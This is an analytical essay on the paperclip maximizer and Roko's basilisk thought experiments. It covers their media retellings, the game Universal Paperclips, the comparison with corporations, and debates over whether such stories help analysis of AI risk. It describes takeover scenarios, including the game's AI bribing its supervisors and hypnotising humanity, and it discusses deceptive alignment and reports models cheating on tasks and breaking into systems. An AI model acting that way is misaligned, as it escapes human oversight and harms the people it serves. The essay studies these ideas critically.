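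The AI in the paperclip story also does harm without malice. Bostrom told Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, that people wrongly picture a superintelligence as a very clever maths nerd, and that science fiction leads them to assume a disaster would need a hostile organisation that programs software to conquer the world. He wanted an example without hostility. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) uses the same contrast to draw readers in, saying that an AI needn't be evil and that some "might just want to make office equipment".

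That line is also a joke. Journalists tend to put the joke before the serious purpose, so a reader who stops early learns only that some clever people are afraid of paperclips. Lists of dangers also obscure the purpose. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) introduces paperclip factories alongside an unstoppable disease and a nuclear war. It calls the factories a thought experiment, but listing them with the other two makes them look like a third forecast. People already know how a disease or a war could kill them, whereas the paperclips stand for some goal that nobody can name yet.

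People retelling the story have favoured the funnier version. In Chen's account, somebody programs the machine to get as many paperclips as possible, and it collects, buys and steals them and perhaps turns the Earth into a factory, so readers can laugh at whoever gave the order. In Yudkowsky's version there is no one to laugh at, because nobody asks for paperclips. LessWrong's replacement name, the squiggle maximizer, is more accurate, but headlines such as Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) still refer to paperclips.

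### A threat to whoever is reading

The basilisk is memorable because it is about the person who hears it, and hearing about it is supposed to put them in danger. This makes telling a friend a mild prank. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the novelist Charles Stross (2018) told anyone in the audience who hadn't known about the basilisk that they were "now doomed to an eternity in AI hell". The anthropologist Beth Singler (2016) ended *Don't read this post*, which announced a conference paper on the basilisk, with "Sorry, but I did warn you." Singler's later article, *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, cites an entry on the Game, an internet prank in which everyone who knows about the Game is playing and anyone who thinks of it loses.

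People who tell the basilisk as a joke presumably don't believe it, since a believer would have good reason to keep quiet. Yudkowsky was shocked that Roko believed it and posted it anyway.

The machine in the basilisk story doesn't exist and has punished nobody, so the story had no real event until Yudkowsky banned discussion of it. In his notice, which Singler reproduces, he hoped that the issues Roko raised were false, forbade all further comment and ended with KILLTHREAD, a command from the old SL4 mailing list. It read as if an expert were sealing off a contaminated room. Without the ban, Slate would have struggled to justify its 2014 headline, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", because the argument alone frightened few of the people who knew it best.

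The same notice made the forum look ridiculous. LessWrong describes its purpose as "refining the art of human rationality", yet its founder had forbidden members to discuss an argument that most of them, when asked later, thought was wrong.

### Playing the maximizer

In October 2017 Frank Lantz, a game designer at New York University, released Universal Paperclips, a free browser game in which the player is the AI. He had meant to spend a weekend on it while learning a programming language, but it took him nine months. *Wired* reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days and that most of them finished it. Lantz gave some of the credit to timing, saying "the meme weather was good for me" because people were already talking about AI safety.

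The game begins with a button that makes one paperclip. Sales pay for machines that make paperclips automatically, and then for better machines. The player trades on the stock market, buys out every competitor and gives the AI's human supervisors hundreds of millions in cash to keep them happy. The player then releases HypnoDrones, which put humanity under the AI's control. After that, factories consume the Earth, and self-copying probes leave to consume everything else.

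The player never has to dislike anybody. Each step is a quick way to make the number go up, so players learn about instrumental convergence by doing it. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review of the game, notes that early on players have to retrain themselves to maximise paperclips rather than wealth. At the end, the player no longer needs the probes, factories and computers, and can scrap them to make the last few of 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips.

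Lantz thinks an absorbing game lets people feel how a pointless goal can take them over completely. Players' reports partly support him. A friend of Rhizome's reviewer sent late-night messages that included "I can cure cancer soon" and "my eyes hurt". The critic Emanuel Maiberg admitted he was embarrassed by how much he enjoyed the game, and he couldn't work out what Lantz was trying to say with it. Intelligent beings can evidently throw themselves into a pointless task. But players eventually stop because their eyes get sore and they have jobs to do, while a paperclip maximizer has no other goal to draw it away.

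Yudkowsky told *Wired* that the game probably gets the core of the idea right. He liked that the AI builds its hypnodrones but doesn't release them until it is ready. However, the game shares the thought experiment's assumptions that the AI has its goal from the start and that no human ever manages to shut it down.

Lantz's best joke is about alignment. Even a superintelligent paperclip maker can't reliably get its own probes to care about paperclips, and some of them drift away from its values, multiply and become a serious threat to it.

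### Is the maximizer really a company?

Two months after the game came out, both Chiang and Stross argued that paperclip maximizers already exist and that we call them corporations.

Chiang, writing for BuzzFeed News, wondered why so many technologists took seriously a scenario that "sounds absurd to most people". He argued that they were used to organisations that pursue one goal, destroy their rivals and ignore the damage. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang joked that the strawberry AI would pitch its plan for the planet to an investor as an overdue disruption of land use policy. He considered whether the warnings were a trick to distract people from what technology companies were doing, but decided that they were probably sincere and that Silicon Valley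 had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

Stross called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and applied the theory of instrumental convergence to them. Whatever its official purpose, a company has to make money or it goes bankrupt or gets taken over by a bigger one. He described the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries together as a paperclip-maximizing ecosystem that kills about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of selling cars.

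The idea caught on. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) shared Stross's talk within days, and more than seven years later Mishra's *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) still recommended it as a piece that changes how you think.

The comparison between companies and misaligned AIs fails as an argument against AI risk. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander agrees that both push hard towards one target and ignore whatever the target leaves out. But this resemblance doesn't show that misaligned AIs are imaginary. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that we will never have fusion power.

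Alexander, a psychiatrist, also distrusts the charge of projection, meaning that people attribute their own faults to something else. He complains about amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must secretly hate them herself, and are then amazed when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. The chronology also counts against Chiang's idea that people fear ruthless machines because they run ruthless companies. Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclips on a mailing list in 2003, and philosophers took up the worry before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Chiang himself observed that Mark Zuckerberg was complacent about AI, although by Chiang's reasoning the head of Facebook should have been afraid of it.

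The comparison also answers an objection Chiang once had. He used to find it odd that a machine could outthink everyone and never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he noticed that companies don't consider this either, although the people who run them could. Alexander gives the example of Facebook. Its employees know that people value seeing their friends offline, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. If so, it is possible to understand what people want without pursuing it, much as the orthogonality thesis implies. Someone who believes this about companies has less reason to find it absurd in a machine.

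Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One replied that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, so the comparison is an argument against AI risk only if capitalism is harmless, and Chiang believes it is harmful. Another pointed out that profit-seeking companies are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so restraining them is part of the solution. A third fairly complained that Alexander had refuted a bad argument without offering a good one for his own side.

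Stross was more careful than Chiang about where the likeness ends:

| | Paperclip maximizer | Corporation, according to Stross |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | One, which it can't change | Its product, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge |
| Workers | Needs no people | Relied entirely on people for its first century and a half, and now automates quickly |
| Rivals | None that matter | Plenty, including some that may swallow it |
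| Lifespan | No limit | Under 20 years for a typical large American company, down from 60 in the 1950s |
| Outside control | None that works | Regulators, who are often slow or too close to the industry |

These differences offer some comfort about companies but little about AI. Regulation has made cars safer; in the 1930s, brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra. But this took decades, and the organisations being regulated need human staff and have to obey courts. Stross thought the law would cope even worse with true AIs because they would change too fast, though in 2017 he saw little sign that humanlike AI was coming soon.

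So the corporate reading mostly restates the worry in more familiar terms, but it adds a claim about priorities. Chiang was far more concerned about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence. Someone could agree with him and still accept every step of the paperclip argument as a possibility. The disagreement is then about how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come, and comparing AI with companies can't settle that. Chiang thought superintelligence was remote, partly because no robot could walk into your kitchen and scramble some eggs, which is now the most dated part of his essay.

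Chiang has since made the point without relying on claims about anyone's unconscious. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an essay in which he compares AI to the consulting firm McKinsey and asks how to stop it from serving as "capital's willing executioners" when companies use it to cut costs. This worry is about AI that does what its owners want, so solving alignment wouldn't remove it. In an interview quoted in NDIAS's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he goes further and says that most of our fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. This may be true of most such fears, but it doesn't account for the fear that an AI will escape its owners' control.

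### From a pun to the White House

The basilisk's association with celebrities began with a pun. On 7 May 2018 Musk tweeted "Rococo basilisk", combining Roko's name with the ornate French style of the eighteenth century. The musician Grimes had thought of the same pun years earlier for a character. Stereogum's *Elon Musk Is Dating Grimes?* (2018) quotes a description of the character as "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but "also kind of like Marie Antoinette".

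The tweet and the description are first-hand, but the well-known story that the joke brought the couple together comes from an unnamed source who spoke to the gossip column Page Six. Fox News' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk is quietly dating musician Grimes* repeats it. According to this source, Musk was planning to make the pun, discovered that Grimes had already made it and got in touch. Stereogum quotes the source as saying that they were "both poking fun at AI". Musk has often warned about AI, but nothing in the episode suggests that he fears this punishment.

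An episode of the television series *Black Mirror* features a basilisk that hijacks both computers and human brains. This basilisk owes more to Langford's "BLIT", the story the name comes from, than to Roko, whose machine relies on an argument and doesn't damage anybody's brain.

Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said in July 2026 that he had discussed the basilisk inside the White House. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) had reported that he planned to leave at the end of June. Krishnan is a better source than an anonymous friend of a celebrity, since he was describing his own conversations. But people discuss the basilisk as a curiosity, or to make fun of those who worry about AI, far more often than they believe in it. His remark is evidence that the story reached the White House, but not that it influenced any policy.

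### Judgement day without God

Many writers have noticed that the basilisk resembles a religious story. In it, a being of immense power will one day judge the living and the dead, know what each of them gave, and torment those who gave too little. Religious thinkers have long asked what happens to people who never heard the message. In Roko's version, the AI spares them, so telling them about it puts them at risk of punishment.

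The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* asks whether the basilisk is just Pascal's wager "for the Soylent set", a reference to the meal-replacement drink. Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* takes its title from a famous hellfire sermon. Stross thinks transhumanism as a whole is "a warmed-over Christian heresy", and that the basilisk resembles some of the nastiest ideas in Presbyterianism.

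Singler, who has studied the comparison most closely, examines how Roko's argument functions in a community that prides itself on having left religion behind, and leaves aside whether the argument is sound. Some members mocked believers as "Goddists", yet, as Singler put it in a remark quoted by Orbiter, "this explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". Singler calls this implicit religion. Outsiders find the story so funny partly because people who scoffed at religion have come up with their own version of hell.

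The likeness is well documented, but its cause is unclear. Writers raised among Christians may have carried an old pattern into a new subject, or any story about a powerful judge and a dangerous secret may turn out similar. Stross favours the first explanation, and traces transhumanism through the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky to a Russian Orthodox thinker, Nikolai Fyodorov. But Tsiolkovsky also derived the rocket equation, which is correct regardless of his religious beliefs, so we can't judge whether an idea is true from its origins.

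The comparison with religion can also be stretched too far. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* acknowledges that readers may object to counting Roko as a literal case of religious belief. The objection is reasonable, because hardly anyone on the forum accepted his argument. The comparison fits the paperclip maximizer even less well, because the maximizer doesn't judge people and wants nothing from them except their atoms. *There’s a Basilisk in the Bathwater* (2024), an article in the journal *Religions*, raises the separate concern that looking only at the most extreme hopes and fears about AI may obscure the larger facts.

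### Science fiction, absurdity and suspicion

Long before Roko's post, science fiction had made readers familiar with the idea of a thought that harms whoever thinks it. In Langford's "BLIT", a terrorist wears goggles that distort his view of the deadly image he sprays, but he later dies in a police cell because he can't stop himself from piecing it together from memory. Greg Egan and Ken MacLeod put Langford's invention into novels in the 1990s, and Stross used it in 2005.

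Bostrom intended the paperclip story as a correction to films about evil robots, but many people still group it with them. This association is no better a reason for disbelief than the comparison with companies, because novelists write about real dangers as well as invented ones. Alexander also pointed out that Chiang, who treats the worry as science fiction, is a science fiction writer himself.

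Other people dismiss the paperclip story because it sounds absurd. This is often sensible, since most claims that sound absurd are false and people don't have time to investigate them all. But what sounds absurd depends heavily on what people are used to. Alexander imagines someone who sees that Hollywood stars talk a lot about global warming and that Hollywood has a sexual harassment problem, and concludes that harassment is the real danger and warming a fantasy. Alexander says this seems sillier than Chiang's argument only because we already accept that warming is real. Nobody knows how many people reject AI risk in this way. Chiang wrote that the scenario sounds absurd to most people, but he gave no figures.

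Engelsberg Ideas argues that such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. This is surely right about the basilisk's popularity, but only half right about the paperclip maximizer. Our intuitions explain why we remember the paperclips, but the thought experiment also raises the question of whether agents with different goals tend to want the same means, which is about agents rather than about us.

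Much of the mockery targets the people who tell the stories. In Defector, Albert Burneko calls the basilisk's supposed fans "the most exhausting humans who ever lived" and complains that they command a critical share of the world economy. He suspects that AI companies' staff predict doom as marketing, or because they enjoy believing that humanity's fate depends on their work. He writes that if there were a 2% chance that blogs would bring the planets into alignment within a decade, you would have to start throwing money at blogs.

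The joke about blogs is good because a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. Burneko's other jokes are weaker. He writes that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity", but two months earlier *Fortune* had reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. He also admits that one of the two Anthropic engineers he was mocking had quit, and quitting would be an odd form of marketing.

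Some of the facts behind this suspicion are well established. Respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists were mostly young, white and male, and a few very rich people have paid for much of the work on AI risk. It is less clear how much of the laughter these facts cause, since Burneko would probably find the basilisk ridiculous whoever told the story. A speaker's wealth is a reason to look for independent support for a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

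### How much weirdness can a movement afford?

Effective altruists have long debated how much of this ridicule they bring on themselves. Some of them talk about "weirdness points", the idea that an audience will tolerate only so many strange opinions from one person or group, so campaigners should limit themselves to the ones that matter most. Someone who wants donations for malaria nets might then avoid mentioning insect feelings or the government of space in the same conversation.

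Dylan Matthews's report from the 2015 conference fits this theory, because he was sympathetic but still ended up writing about the strangest argument he heard there. But one article can't show that people have a fixed amount of patience for odd claims. Hearing one that turns out to be right might make them more patient with the next.

Keeping quiet about strange opinions can also do harm. The view that AI is dangerous was one of those opinions, and few computer scientists had looked into it. If the people who took it seriously had kept quiet to save their credibility for more respectable causes, research on it would have started later.

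More discipline would not have kept effective altruists from being associated with the basilisk either. They never campaigned on it, and the forum where it appeared had banned discussion of it, but other people kept bringing it up.

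## Do the thought experiments help or distort serious analysis of AI risk?

A thought experiment can show that something is possible, by describing a case without contradiction, and it can show which assumption a conclusion depends on. It can't establish a probability, a timetable or a policy, because those depend on facts that nobody can settle by imagining them. People who complain that the paperclip maximizer or Roko's basilisk distorts the study of AI risk usually mean that someone has tried to derive one of those three things from a story.

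By this standard, the paperclip story is a decent piece of analysis. Readers can fairly easily see that the argument still needs evidence that people will build such a machine and that nobody will be able to stop it. A reader who concludes that disaster is likely, or due by 2030, has added something that isn't in the story.

The basilisk does worse. Decision theorists may find its question about threats useful, but it provides no evidence about how dangerous AI is, and the popular version adds a policy that Roko opposed.

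Some critics think the thought experiments have done harm well beyond misleading careless readers, by shaping which dangers researchers study, which policies they recommend and who gets funding.

### Would anyone switch it on?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that fears of catastrophic misalignment, as illustrated by the paperclip maximizer, overlook how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. In their view, a system has to do well in many small jobs before anyone trusts it with a big one, so nobody would give a machine that takes orders too literally control of the world's steel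 supply.

This answers the obedient-factory version well, but it assumes that companies withdraw systems that break rules to finish a task, and so far they often haven't. Developers have kept releasing models that cheat on programming problems, presumably because customers find them useful anyway.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users. One of their examples of slow adoption is a tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals tried it. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* counters with a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without approval from a hospital committee. It also cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, went offline briefly and then returned. If the boldest adopters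 determine how quickly AI spreads, they may give a system important work long before anyone has good reason to trust it.

Early tests also can't catch a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on the controls that already protect banks and power stations.

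The AI Futures Project thinks this could work while AI is roughly as capable as people. It compares using the plan against a much more capable AI to choosing a good password when your enemy is Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, which can't be settled by the examples of the paperclip factory and the robot in the shop.

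*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree about more than their titles suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, authors from both camps wrote that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They advised treating every system as possibly misaligned and never giving one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also want independent audits, whistleblower protection and more expertise inside governments. Someone could support all of these positions without knowing about the paperclip maximizer.

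### Risks that may turn out to be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might reveal the risk was zero all along. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but the true chance was already either 0% or 100%, and further measurements could show which. A forecast of a 10% chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet. The paperclip scenario is speculative because it depends on assumptions about AI systems that could be false.

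The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 are below 16% and a quarter are above 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about a person's yearly risk of dying in one. The group also recalls that in early March 2020, many sensible people thought the prediction of a global Covid pandemic depended on too many unproven assumptions to be worth planning for. It mentions a false alarm as well, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet.

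The distinction is clearer than its critics admit, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid YR4 because it might have been dangerous, and their measurements settled whether it was. Narayanan and Kapoor want something similar for AI, including more money for research on risks, early warning systems and compulsory reporting of incidents. The AI Futures Project reads them as telling governments to neglect speculative risks, though it concedes that they never explicitly say so.

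*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, rejects numerical estimates of the danger as false precision. A probability can come from counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or from an exact model, as in poker. Neither is available for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Müller and Spielkamp argue that once someone multiplies even a 1% chance of catastrophe by a nearly endless series of future generations, no violation of anyone's rights today can seem as important.

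That objection works against calculations that rely on astronomical numbers of future people, which Thorstad has also criticised. It is weaker against an argument about the eight billion people alive now.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends acting on rough numbers and argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. They had no large trials to cite, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said its target was at most one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was nearer one in 100. For AI that could threaten our species, Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has about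 one serious accident per ten million flights.

The principle needs a limit. NASA's target for a crew of seven amounts to 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. To keep expected deaths that low with eight billion lives at stake, the risk would have to be below about one in 100 trillion, and nobody could show that any powerful technology was that safe. Price sees the resemblance to Pascal's mugging, but answers that we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. His answer is enough to show that the risk deserves attention, but not to determine how much to spend on it or which laws to pass.

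### From a story to a policy

The paperclip story has one machine and one fatal mistake. If AI danger takes that form, it is natural to restrict the technology to as few people as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies nonproliferation and think they would make the world more fragile, since everyone would depend on a few companies and models. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences through society so that no single failure is fatal. To stop AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would improve email filters and staff training, because a model asked to write a persuasive message has no information about how the sender plans to use it.

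They admit that releasing models openly helps defenders and weakens monopolies but could also put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. Which policy is safer depends on which kind of AI we get, and the story assumes an answer to that question.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about AI risk policy in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that criminals and terrorists could misuse AI, but set a high bar for measures that act before there is evidence of harm, restrict companies instead of wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons partly worked because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and think rival states can match the leading models within months. This point is about enforcement, so it would matter even if the paperclip story were an accurate forecast.

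*Insidious Imaginaries*, by the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025), gives a more alarming example of a story turning into a policy proposal. It describes a 2019 paper in which Bostrom imagines that some future invention could devastate civilisation. One of the remedies is for everybody to wear a "freedom tag" whose cameras and microphones report to the authorities, with AI watching for misuse. Grba fears that the idea will help authoritarian governments. At most, the imagined case shows that ordinary policing would fail if such an invention existed. It gives no reason to think that one does, and it can't show whether the surveillance would be worse than the danger.

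### Whose future is at stake?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves explosively, and cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument, which goes roughly like this:

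1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six ideologies are closely tied to it.
2. The seven share members, rich backers and a vision of superior beings who replace or transform humanity.
3. This vision drives the race to build AGI.
4. The race produces systems with no defined purpose, which nobody can properly test. They use enormous resources, and the harm falls mostly on marginalised people.
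5. Talk of extinction lets the companies responsible present themselves as guardians of humanity.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres, who spent years among longtermists, says that people who predict doom and people who want to build AI faster are on the same side. According to Torres, both camps imagine the same digital, immortal, space-faring future and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru remembers hearing more than ten years ago, from someone who had been to an effective altruism conference, that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else. Dylan Matthews reported the same kind of reasoning in 2015.

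The bundle fits Bostrom very well. He was an Extropian and a transhumanist, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. It fits the wider effective altruism movement less well, because about half of the money that the movement's organisations directed in 2025 went to global health, and its members are divided over longtermism. The origins of a technical claim about AI also don't show that the claim is false.

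The fourth step is the best part of the argument, though, and it doesn't depend on the other four. Gebru and Torres want companies to build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose, because nobody can design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Many people who fear a paperclip maximizer would agree, because a company that built only narrow, well-tested tools would never build one.

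Torres also objects to a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky compares one person suffering fifty years of torture with an unimaginable number of people each feeling an eyelash in their eye. Yudkowsky calculates that the torture is the lesser harm, which Torres cites as an example of rationalists' robotic thinking. But the case isolates the premise that enough tiny harms add up to more than one terrible harm. Many people who consider the case reject that premise, and letting people examine a premise is a good use of a thought experiment.

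Müller and Spielkamp are more sympathetic to concern for the future, and say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. But they argue that putting extinction first, which looks neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction, pushes aside dignity, justice and other values that are harder to count. They also say that the usual framing leads people to treat superintelligence as inevitable, so they ask how to align it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it. This is true of many company executives, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build it.

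Müller and Spielkamp's point about institutions is harder to answer. Human rights abuses can weaken democracy, a weak democracy may fail to cooperate with others, and countries that can't cooperate may be helpless when a real catastrophe threatens. They think this chain is about as plausible as misaligned AI but gets far less attention because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that confirming this bias would require research. The paperclip story leaves out parliaments, courts and trade unions, so it won't correct the bias.

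Grba thinks the fears also serve business, because the large AI companies that warn about AGI and call for licences are likely to be the ones who get them. That is a good reason to examine the details of any licensing law, but a company can profit from a true warning. Less convincingly, Grba objects that software with a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. The theory of instrumental convergence is only that control could be useful for some other purpose.

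One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes their subject "a very easy thing to talk about", but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

### A sceptic on the inside

Effective altruists have themselves produced some of the most careful criticism. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with a researcher at Bostrom's institute. Garfinkel found the classic arguments quite convincing at first, but on closer inspection he thought they relied on vague concepts such as "general intelligence" and "goals", and on toy examples that are weak evidence about real machines. Apart from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work, very little writing set out the case for accidental extinction, and hardly any sceptical expert had answered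 it point by point.

Garfinkel doubted, first, that one system would suddenly leap far ahead of everything else. AI had been learning to do a few more human tasks each year. If that continued, the first machine able to do everything a person can do would arrive in a world already full of very capable systems. People would have seen smaller failures by then and had time to respond. He compared this with climate change, which governments have handled badly, but much better than they would have if the climate had changed overnight.

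Events have partly supported his view. Models have cheated, evaded restrictions and broken into other companies' computers without causing a global catastrophe, and researchers have studied each failure. But these warnings help only if people act on them in time, and gradual progress can still be very fast.

Garfinkel also questioned how the stories separate ability from goals. In the paperclip story, the machine is already brilliant and only its goal is left to choose. In machine learning, the same training shapes both what a system can do and how it behaves. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter, yet engineers have trained machines to do both, so perhaps they can also train machines to follow preferences that nobody can state precisely. Language models have since supported his argument that machines can learn to understand such preferences, but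 they may not reliably act on what they understand.

He answers the counting argument for instrumental convergence with an analogy. An aircraft with 100 windows that open has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of open and closed windows, and only one has every window closed. That doesn't mean aircraft will probably fly with a window open, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Similarly, most conceivable preferences about the matter in a room would involve tearing up the furniture, but evolution didn't give people such preferences. The risk from AI depends on whether the process that produces AI systems favours safe ones, and the analogy shows that counting can't settle this. But it doesn't show that training resembles aircraft design, where engineers can see whether a window is open.

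Garfinkel nevertheless supported the growth of AI safety research and thought it among the best ways to improve the long-term future. He objected to effective altruists' confidence in the arguments. He worried that they were telling people to abandon other good work for AI before those arguments were ready, and he was uncomfortable that millions of dollars and many careers rested partly on a few recent blog posts.

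Other members, including Abi Olvera and MacAskill, disagree with the loudest pessimists. If Olvera is right that these pessimists are a minority, outsiders who judge the field by its most vivid stories are judging it by people who don't represent most of it.

### Did the stories see it coming?

Defenders of the paperclip story reply that it pointed to the alignment problem before anyone had systems in which to study it. Bostrom published it in 2003, thirteen years before OpenAI's researchers described the boat that circled a lagoon for points. If researchers wait for examples, they may start too late. The AI Futures Project argues similarly for early work in general, noting that we now wish earlier generations had prescribed fewer antibiotics and built more houses.

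The paperclip story has a mixed record as a forecast. It correctly predicted that a machine could, without malice, pursue something other than what its makers wanted. But it encouraged people to expect a single simple goal, which today's models show no sign of having. Readers of the factory version also expected machines to misunderstand instructions, which has turned out to be a smaller problem than cheating.

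The insight did not depend on the paperclip story, because Norbert Wiener had already given much the same warning about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960. The story mainly made his point memorable and extended it to how such a machine would respond to people who tried to correct it. Researchers now study that question in experiments. The basilisk thought experiment has had no comparable success.

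### Do doom headlines crowd out other worries?

Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024.

One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

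The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines. The p-value is adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually call an effect significant only if this value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
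| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Of the seven estimates of their effect on worry about immediate harm, only one is negative. It is the largest of the seven and narrowly missed statistical significance, but the decrease didn't recur in the bigger third experiment. Its results imply that a decrease of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

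Throughout, participants were more worried about immediate harms, rating them as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them. Yet they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, although human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps they rated any serious harm highly, or found extinction hard to imagine.

A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments measured what participants thought after reading a few headlines once, not what editors print, legislators debate or donors fund. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint is largely about money and political attention, which the study didn't examine. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present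 problems. The study also used headlines rather than thought experiments, so we still don't know how hearing the paperclip thought experiment affects people's views.

Later work suggests that warnings of extinction can change minds without changing what people do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, argue that extinction messages haven't produced sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If so, campaigners who want public support have practical reasons to leave out the paperclip thought experiment.

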